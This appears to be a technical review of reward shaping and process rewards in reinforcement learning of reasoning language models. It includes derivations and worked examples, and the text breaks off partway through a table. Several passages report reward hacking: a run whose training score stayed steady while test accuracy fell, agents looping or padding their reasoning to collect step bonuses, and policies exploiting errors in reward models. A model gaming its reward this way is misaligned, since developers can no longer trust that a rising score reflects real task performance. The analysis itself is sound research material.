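# Reward shaping with intermediate supervision in reinforcement learning of reasoning language models

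## Reinforcement learning of reasoning models and how it breaks down

Reasoning language models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and an update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. This check is usually the only source of reward. Reward shaping adds rewards or penalties for intermediate steps or for the form of the output, to stabilize training and discourage responses that run too long, repeat themselves or stop partway.

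### From a checked answer to an update

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. The policy is the model itself, with parameters $\theta$. In state $s_t$, it assigns each possible next token $a_t$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. When it ends, a verifier returns the outcome reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

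Such a reward takes little compute, but it is sparse, so a policy that almost never earns it gets very little training signal. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

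The update itself is a policy gradient. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the direction of steepest increase:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes token $a_t$ more likely. The weight $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the move. In the simplest version, $A_t$ is the return, the total reward from that point to the end of the rollout. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each update uses only a small sample of rollouts.

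Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces noise in the gradient estimate. For example, suppose a policy makes a single choice between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, governed by one parameter through a logistic function. The first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The log-probability gradient is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second, so weighting it by the raw reward gives an update of either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from both rewards makes the update 0.25 for either token, which keeps the average the same and reduces the variance to zero. A baseline never removes all the variance in real training, but Lambert shows that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it depends only on the state. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

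### How PPO and GRPO obtain the advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline. A second model, the critic, predicts the expected return $V(s_t)$ from each partial response, and the advantage adds up the critic's surprises from that token onward:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the rewards that actually followed rather than on the critic's predictions. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the sum equals the return minus $V(s_t)$. In Lambert's example, a rollout ends with a reward of 0.73, and the critic's prediction rises from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end. The early token therefore gets an advantage of 0.28 and the last one gets zero. The critic lets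 credit differ from token to token, but it is a second model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token receives a reward.

For these reasons DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

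$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The right-hand side contains no $t$. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same number.

Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy. They compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clip the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a range around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

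### Four rollouts worked by hand

Suppose a policy attempts one math problem four times, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per attempt. Rollouts A and B reach the right answer, and C makes an error. D reasons soundly but hits the limit before stating an answer, so the verifier scores it as wrong.

| Rollout | Tokens | Result | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if D had finished correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
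| A | 600 | correct | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| B | 900 | correct | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| C | 500 | wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.73 |
| D | 2,000 | sound, truncated | 0 | −1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Dividing by $G$, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. (Code that divides by $G-1$ gives ±0.87.) All 2,000 tokens of D become less probable, including every correct step. The truncation also affects the other rollouts, as the last column shows. If D had been scored as correct, the mean would have been 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the truncation raised the credit given to A and B and reduced the penalty on C, the only rollout that contained a mistake.

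The first 400 tokens of C may be flawless, yet they get the same −1 as the line with the error. *Range-GRPO* (2026) still describes GRPO as giving all tokens in a response the same advantage. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only statistically, over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in the successful ones.

Rollouts with equal advantages can still differ in influence because they differ in length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout first, so A and D carry the same total weight and each token of D counts for less than a third as much as a token of A. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead averages over all tokens in the group, which would give D half of the total weight here. It argues that the original rule penalizes gibberish in long responses too weakly and so lets length and entropy grow. In *Practical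 Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's record of runs on small budgets, Verma (2026) blames token-level averaging for the same growth because it favors verbose correct answers. Both explanations are possible because averaging over all tokens amplifies long rollouts whether their advantages are positive or negative, so the effect on length should depend on whether the long rollouts are mostly right or mostly wrong.

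If all four rollouts are correct, the mean is 1, each reward minus the mean is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all four fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all the rollouts in a group of size $G$ receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of four, this probability is 12.5% at $p = 0.5$ and about 66% at $p = 0.9$. For groups of sixteen, it is only 19% at $p = 0.9$, but 85% at $p = 0.99$. The policy therefore gets little signal from problems it has mastered or problems beyond its reach. Verma reports a run on a task that was too hard, in which the reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run before realizing that the model was learning normally from the other steps.

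### What "unstable" means

*DAPO* reports that its initial run with plain GRPO scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's own training of a model of the same size. The paper attributes the gap to entropy collapse, noisy rewards and instability. In this literature, "instability" can refer to several measurements, which do not always change together.

**Gradient variance** is the spread of the estimated update across random samples of rollouts from the same policy. Measuring it directly requires recomputing the gradient on many fresh samples, so training logs usually record proxies such as the size of the gradient. Verma treats spikes in that size as a warning. A larger share of unanimous groups also increases the variance because, as *DAPO* points out, these groups leave fewer prompts with any signal in each batch, and an average over fewer prompts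 is noisier.

**Entropy**, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ averaged over positions, measures how spread out the policy's choice of next token is. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Reinforcement tends to lower entropy because raising the probability of whatever succeeded concentrates the distribution. Clipping can lower it further by making it hard for rare tokens to become more likely. *DAPO* calculates that, with the usual clipping range, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. When entropy falls too far, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and tend to earn identical rewards.

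A rise in entropy can also be a problem. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) documents surges late in the training of two small models on tasks that involve acting in an environment, with the reward stalling or, in one case, dropping abruptly after the spike. A fall in entropy, meanwhile, may be healthy, because a policy that has found good answers should concentrate its probability on them. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, therefore diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in the outcome reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution. It compares two runs with different batch sizes whose entropy followed almost the same path per step, and the run with the larger batch performed much better throughout.

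**Truncation rate** is the share of rollouts that reach the length limit before they finish. Khatri and colleagues found that at a batch size of 768 rollouts, rates of 10–15% typically destabilized training, and performance did not recover without intervention. Their stable recipe kept the rate below 5% for more than 90% of training on an 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute the harm partly to truncated samples dropping out, which shrinks the effective batch. Consistent with this, a run with batches of 2,048 tolerated occasional rates near 7%. The evidence is mostly correlational, so runaway length could be a symptom of a policy that is already deteriorating as well as a cause.

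**The reward curve** plots average reward against training steps. A flat stretch may mean convergence, a run of unanimous groups or a policy that has stopped exploring. A rising or steady curve can also mislead if the reward no longer tracks performance on the task. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on a separate test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, a case of reward hacking. Small differences between curves may also be due to chance. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the same recipe three times, the estimated final pass rate varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and they treat gaps below 0.02 as noise.

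**Training collapse** is a sudden and lasting fall in reward or accuracy. It differs from entropy collapse, a loss of spread in the policy that may or may not lead to training collapse. Whether a run can recover depends partly on the model. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, some runs with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter models but failed on a larger one.

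### Degenerate outputs

Unstable training often shows in a model's outputs before the average metrics. Six kinds of output recur in unstable runs. The examples are hypothetical responses to a request for 17 × 24, which is 408.

- **Overlong:** the response finishes but uses far more tokens than the problem needs. "The answer is 408. Let me verify this by a seventh method."
- **Truncated:** the length limit cuts the response off. "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 +"
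- **Looping:** the same words return without progress. "Wait, let me check. Wait, let me check. Wait, let me check."
- **Padded with empty steps:** the text has the layout of reasoning but adds nothing. "Step 4: We now consider our result. Step 5: We proceed to the next step."
- **Nearly empty:** the response stops after a handful of tokens, with little or no working. "The answer is"
- **Mixed in language:** the working switches language partway. "17 × 20 = 340, 然后加上 68, so the total is 408."

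These overlap, since a loop usually runs until the length limit truncates it. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in many of its excessively long samples. Length alone is weaker evidence of a fault, since a hard problem may need thousands of tokens, and rollout D in the worked example was sound.

### Three things called shaping

Researchers use "reward shaping" for at least three different interventions, and rollout D shows how they differ.

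Rewarding individual steps changes which tokens in a rollout get credit. A process reward model, a learned model that scores intermediate steps, could reward D's correct steps and lower C's score at the line where it went wrong.

Penalties on the form of the output depend on properties such as length, repetition or a change of language, so they can be applied without judging the reasoning. A length penalty would lower D's reward, and perhaps slightly B's, even if both had reached the right answer.

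When a rollout is unfinished and has no final answer to check, the trainer can give it a reward of zero, give it a negative reward, or leave it out of the update, which is called overlong filtering. Overlong filtering adds no reward or penalty, yet *DAPO* groups it with a graded length penalty under the name "Overlong Reward Shaping". An experiment that switches on both at once cannot show whether the policy improved because it stopped learning from rollouts wrongly scored as failures or because it learned to write less.

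## Adding reward without changing the best policy

Designers add intermediate rewards to help a policy reach the original goal, but the extra reward can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an early experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in a loop, collecting a bonus repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting as much reward when the agent loses progress as it adds when the agent gains it.

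### The theorem and its proof

A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. For a language model, this could be the estimated chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. When the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the trainer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume something further about the task.

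The proof is short when $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models. A rollout passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished response. The added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice, with a plus sign when the policy arrives at the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi(s_T) = 0$, a rollout that originally earned $R$ now earns $R - \Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not choose the prompt $s_0$, so the return on that prompt shifts by the same amount for every policy. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same.

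### Why the potential must end at zero

Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping can change the best policy if the final potential is not zero. In his example, an episode can end in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping and $\gamma = 1$, the last move receives 1,000 in the first case and 110 in the second, so the agent prefers the wrong ending. In general, the shaped return contains the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, which depends on the agent's actions. Setting the final potential to zero removes this term, and the shaping reward at the last step then subtracts the potential of the state before it.

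Grześ notes that with $\gamma = 1$, any other constant would also work, as long as all endings share it. With $\gamma < 1$, the leftover term would shrink as the episode got longer, so a positive constant would favor short responses.

The rule is easy to miss because a model that scores partial responses usually scores the finished response too. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reduces the total shaping reward for a response to the score of its completed reasoning, and presents the scheme as policy-invariant. Grześ warns about nonzero final scores, so telescoping alone cannot justify the claim of policy invariance.

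A numerical check can also miss the error. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tried four potentials on a three-state task and found the same best policy each time. With a potential of 1 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The change is $-1 + 0.81$, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the end state, which should have been zero. The task had only one end state, so the error had little chance to change the best policy.

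### The potential as a baseline

Telescoping also works from the middle of a rollout. If the only original reward is $R$ at the end, the return from step $t$ becomes

$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = R - \Phi(s_t).$$

The shaped return is the original return minus a baseline, $\Phi(s_t)$. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same shift for language models. Because $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the state, it can affect the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value.

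PPO already uses potential-based shaping, with its critic's prediction as the potential. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced PPO's advantage formula, shows that the formula is a sum of shaped rewards. Each shaped reward is one of the critic's prediction errors, and $\lambda$ discounts the later ones, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the current error, $\delta_t$.

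Adding a separate potential to PPO therefore changes nothing if the critic is perfect. A critic trained on the shaped rewards learns to predict $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and the two $\Phi$ terms cancel in every $\delta_t$. The potential can help only while the critic is still inaccurate.

In plain GRPO the effect disappears for a different reason. If the trainer adds up all the rewards in a rollout and gives every token the same advantage, each rollout's total is $R_i - \Phi(s_0)$. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes $\Phi(s_0)$, and the standard deviation does not change either. Computing the step rewards then costs something and has no effect on the update. (If the trainer estimates $\Phi(s_0)$ afresh for each rollout, the estimation errors do not cancel, and shaping adds noise.)

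### One wrong solution under four credit rules

Suppose a policy writes a four-step solution that ends in a wrong answer. The estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.6 after the first step, 0.2 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The final potential is zero, so the step rewards are +0.1, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, which sum to −0.5, or $-\Phi(s_0)$.

| Step | Potential before and after | Step reward alone ($\lambda=0$) | Partly discounted ($\lambda=0.5$) | Return from the step ($\lambda=1$) | Plain GRPO, half the group correct |
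|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.14 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 → 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.48 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

The step rewards assign most of the penalty to step 2, where the chance of success fell sharply, and a small credit to step 1. The return from each step also penalizes step 2 most, but it penalizes step 1 almost as heavily, even though step 1 improved the solution. Plain GRPO gives all four steps the same penalty, based on the result of the whole rollout.

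The penalty on step 1 is noise that averages out over many rollouts. After step 1 the chance of success is 0.6. A successful continuation gives that step a return of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$, and a failed one gives it −0.5. The average is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.1$, which equals the step reward. If the potentials are accurate, the two rules give the same average, and the step reward is less noisy.

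A trainer has to assign each step reward to its own step for it to have an effect in GRPO. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, define the credit for each token as the usual group advantage plus a term for its segment, computed from the change in estimated success. These segment terms affect the update even when they sum to zero over the rollout. For example, a credit of +1 on one step and −1 on another makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

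The invariance proof is about total returns, so it does not automatically cover this hybrid. *TACO* (2026), which studies language models that use tools, gives the telescoping proof but calls it a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, because the method applies the signal under GRPO's normalization and only approximates the state value. *PGPO* (2026) likewise turns potential differences into an advantage signal, for agents that act over several turns. It describes its method as inspired by the classical result, which assumes fixed potentials.

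### Step bonuses, milestones and cutoffs

A fixed bonus of 0.1 for every reasoning step can reward padding more than solving the problem. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct response with three steps earns 1.3 in total, while a wrong one with 15 steps earns 1.5. The bonus looks like a potential difference, with a potential that rises by 0.1 at each step, but the accumulated potential is never subtracted. Subtracting it at the last step would bring the total bonus to zero for both responses. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that, in tasks that terminate, repeated bonuses can likewise favor longer episodes or delay the ending.

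In text generation, potentials stop such exploits because the final step subtracts any shaping reward gained from earlier rises in potential. The usual explanation is that an agent gains nothing from a loop because it returns to the same state and therefore the same potential. This doesn't apply to a language model, which never returns to an earlier state because each token makes the text longer. A scoring model could, for example, rate "let me check" higher the fifth time than the first.

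A one-time bonus cannot accumulate, but, as Wang and colleagues note, it can still change which trajectory is preferable. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a policy succeeds 70% of the time if it solves a problem directly and 60% of the time if it first writes a formal plan. A bonus of 0.2 for the plan raises the expected reward of planning from 0.6 to 0.8, above the 0.7 for solving directly. If the plan instead raises the potential by 0.2, the last step subtracts the 0.2, so planning still earns 0.6 and solving directly remains better.

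A bonus of 0.05 would not have changed the ranking in this case. The converse theorem allows such exceptions, because it shows only that rewards other than potential differences may change the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every nontrivial environment has some rewards that preserve the optimal policy without being potential differences. To check that a given bonus is one of them, the designer must know how much better the best action is than its alternatives, which training is supposed to find out.

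The rule that terminal states must have zero potential is easiest to break by accident when rollouts are truncated. Grześ counts any state where a rollout stops as terminal, even if the task could have continued. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also requires zero potential when the trainer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

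In the earlier group of four rollouts, A and B were correct, C was wrong, and D reasoned soundly but hit the length limit. If the potential is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.9 where D stops, and the trainer doesn't reset it to zero there, D's total is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, close to the 0.5 that a correct answer earns. D's GRPO advantage changes from −1 to +0.42, and the update makes all 2,000 of its tokens more likely. Even if 0.9 is accurate, answering from that point would earn no more on average than hitting the limit. If 0.9 is too high, hitting the limit earns more on average than answering.

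Resetting the potential gives D the same total as C. Shaping then preserves the original objective, which treats truncation as failure, whether or not that is a sensible way to score D.

### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential improves as training proceeds, so the same partial response may get different scores at different times. Behboudian and colleagues describe an extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), which uses

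$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

where each potential carries the time at which the agent reached that state. The trainer subtracts the value it originally added, so the sum still telescopes. If a state scores 0.6 on arrival and the trainer subtracts a revised score of 0.4 on departure, 0.2 stays in the total.

Shaping rewards can also fail to cancel when the potential depends on a changing subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model to propose subgoals for an agent and to rate its progress toward the current one. At each step, their formula rates the states before and after the action against the old subgoal, then switches to the new one. If a state rates 0.9 on the completed subgoal and 0.1 on the next, the trainer adds 0.9 and later subtracts only 0.1. Apart from discounting, the agent gains 0.8 from the switch, which makes it a milestone bonus. Their pilot training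 runs had shaping turned off, so they did not test whether this matters in practice.

Behboudian and colleagues found a more consequential error in a published method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice. They proved that the method does not preserve the optimal policy even if the potential starts at zero, contrary to the original claim. Their corrected version preserved the optimal policy but no longer sped up learning, even with good advice. Their own alternative applies the advice directly to the agent's choices and fades it out over time.

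*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using predicted remaining length as a potential, and says that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy are updated together. This is compatible with Devlin and Kudenko's result. A trainer can freeze the potential while scoring a batch of rollouts and update it afterward, so that the shaping terms telescope exactly in every rollout. The rewards still change between batches, however, so a critic trained on the old ones has to adjust to the new ones.

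*Length Value Model* also requires the shaping term and the return to use the same discount. A small mismatch adds up over a long response. If the trainer uses $\gamma = 0.99$ in the shaping term but does not discount the return, each token loses 1% of the next state's potential. With potentials near 0.5, a 1,000-token response loses $\Phi(s_0)$ plus about 5 points, and those 5 points are five times the reward for a correct answer.

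Normalization can cause similar trouble. Dividing all rewards by the same number is harmless, but subtracting a batch average from each step reward adds a fixed bonus or penalty per step. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists reward normalization and learned critics among the parts of modern training where the guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and considers it unresolved how a fast-changing potential affects stability.

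### Speed, exploration and inaccurate critics

The theorem identifies the best policy, but it does not say how quickly training finds it. In principle, an ideal potential makes learning very easy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove that if $\Phi$ is the value under optimal play, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then judge an action without waiting for the outcome. (Step 1 of the worked example could earn +0.1 because its potentials described the current policy, which does not always continue optimally.)

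Even this potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it in 2025 on a 25-by-25 grid with an agent that learns a table of action values. The agent converged when those values started at 0 or 0.01, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1. PPO and GRPO do not choose actions from such a table, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. Still, the result shows that learning speed depends on the learner's starting point as well as on the quality of the potential. Hounwanou and colleagues add that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount and direct exploration away from useful states.

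In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, Forbes and colleagues tested three earlier methods for adding an exploration bonus without changing the optimal policy. None did better than simply giving the agent the bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Their own method, which adjusts the bonus only when it would change the preferred action, did better.

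Potential-based shaping is unlikely to help language models much with exploration. If no rollout ever succeeds, $R$ is always zero and the full return from each step is $-\Phi(s_t)$. This depends only on the state, so it acts as a baseline and contributes nothing to the expected gradient, leaving the policy with no average direction in which to improve. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, gives up invariance for this reason. It keeps the final potential, so a failed attempt that got further scores higher, while every passing attempt still outscores every failing one. However, a policy that passes less often can still have a higher average score. If a pass scores 1, a policy that passes 40% of the time and otherwise scores 0.5 averages 0.7, while one that passes 50% of the time and otherwise scores 0 averages only 0.5.

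Inaccurate potentials are safe only if later rewards can correct them. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this correction when they use small, error-prone models to generate potentials for robot tasks. Their argument assumes that the agent maximizes the full shaped return, so it does not apply to a trainer that credits each step with only that step's reward.

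Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the policy can write one of two steps. A plain step leaves both the potential and the true chance of success at 0.5. A confident-sounding step lowers the true chance to 0.2, but the scoring model raises the potential to 0.8. The step rewards are 0 and +0.3, so training on them alone favors the worse step. The full returns average $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, which favors the better step, because the mistaken 0.8 is added at one step and subtracted at the next. With PPO's usual $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, some of the critic's error remains in the advantage.

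An accurate potential can also do harm if its weight is too high. Singh and colleagues estimated the chance of success by sampling continuations, normalized the step differences and added them to the GRPO advantage of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With weights up to 1, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of plain GRPO after the same number of updates. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower. The part of the update that came from treating steps differently still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, but entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 and the policy moved much further from its starting point than in the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the step reward.

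## What an intermediate reward can measure

An intermediate reward scores reasoning that has not yet reached an answer. Researchers have based this score on human judgments of each step, the estimated chance that the attempt will still succeed, the probabilities that two models assign to each token, the answer a model gives when stopped early, and overlap with a known solution. These measures can give the same reasoning different scores, so the choice of measure affects what the policy learns.

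### Whether the steps are correct

Early process reward models learned from people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the solution would have to undo in order to succeed. The label for step $i$ is

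$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if steps } 1,\dots,i \text{ contain no major mistake} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every step after the first mistake therefore gets 0, even if it is true on its own.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) labels a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it is ambiguous, such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. It trains its model only on labels up to the first incorrect step.

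A process reward model reads the solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts the probability $r_i$ that the label is 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

During reinforcement learning, the trainer can assign $r_i$ as a reward to the last token of the step. In PPO, the earlier tokens get credit for it through their return.

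The main drawback of labeling steps by hand is the labor it takes. Uesato and colleagues kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions after discarding about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or flagged a problem as ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used their reward model to pick the best of many sampled solutions and did not train a policy with it.

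Uesato and colleagues trained policies using an early method that repeatedly selects good samples and imitates them. Step labels made little difference to how often the final answer was wrong, but they affected the reasoning. A model trained on final answers, with almost no human reasoning to imitate, made reasoning mistakes in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step labels. Both figures are rough because the raters often disagreed.

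Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second language model, the completer. From the end of each step, the completer writes $N$ continuations, and a program compares their answers $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The hard label is 1 if any continuation is correct, and the soft label is the fraction that are correct:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } a_j = a^*\big], \qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

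With $N=8$, the number they used for their training data, a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more continuations. This is because a completer that recovers from a wrong step with probability $p$ gives that step a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p=0.1$, a wrong step gets a hard label of 1 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

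Wang, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used its scores as rewards at the end of each step. PPO with these rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with a learned outcome reward raised it to 31.3%. They did not compare either method with the now-standard use of rewards from a program that checks the answer.

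Labels from continuations measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether a step is correct. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates labels of correctness from labels of value, and notes that a logically correct step may not make a correct answer more likely. Some of the newer models it lists predict both, with separate outputs.

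A reward model trained to predict outcomes can also end up measuring whether the steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues trained one only to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. They found that its predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcomes it was trained on, but caution that this may be specific to their grade-school problems.

### Whether a step makes success more likely

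A progress reward pays for the change in the chance of success. If $p_\mu(s)$ is the probability that a policy $\mu$ reaches the right answer from partial solution $s$, the reward for the step from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$ is

$$\Delta_k = p_\mu(s_k) - p_\mu(s_{k-1}).$$

The step reward $\Delta_k$ is a potential difference, with the chance of success as the potential. To estimate that chance, the trainer either samples continuations and checks their answers with a program, or uses a model trained to predict the result. The trainer then gives $\Delta_k$ to every token in the step or only to the last one.

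*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that $\mu$, which it calls the prover, should be a different policy from the one being trained. If the two are the same, $\Delta_k$ has the same average as the credit the ordinary policy gradient already gives, so it can only reduce noise. A different prover adds information. Suppose the policy being trained almost never solves a problem, with or without a good plan, while another model succeeds 30% of the time without the plan and 60% with it. The plan's measured progress is close to zero under the first policy but +0.3 under the other model.

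*Rewarding Progress* found that weak provers can substantially improve a stronger policy. A prover that solves the problem from any starting point would be useless, because its chance of success would never change.

However, if the trainer uses another prover and credits each step only with its own $\Delta_k$, the policy learns to write steps that help the prover, whether or not they help the policy itself.

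Sampling takes a lot of compute, and the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations and a true chance of success of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Many steps change the chance of success by less than that. A learned model takes less compute to run and can smooth out the noise, but it makes its own errors, which a policy may learn to exploit.

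### A useless step and a repaired mistake

Consider a five-step solution to 17 × 24. Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 at the prompt and then changes as shown.

| Step | Mistake-free so far? | Chance of success | Chance that the hard label is 1 ($N=8$) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 17 × 20 = 340 | 1 | 0.8 | over 99% | +0.2 |
| 2. 340 is an even number | 1 | 0.8 | over 99% | 0 |
| 3. 17 × 4 = 78 | 0 | 0.3 | 94% | −0.5 |
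| 4. Check: 17 × 4 is 68, not 78 | 0 | 0.9 | over 99% | +0.6 |
| 5. 340 + 68 = 408 | 0 | 1 | 100% | +0.1 |

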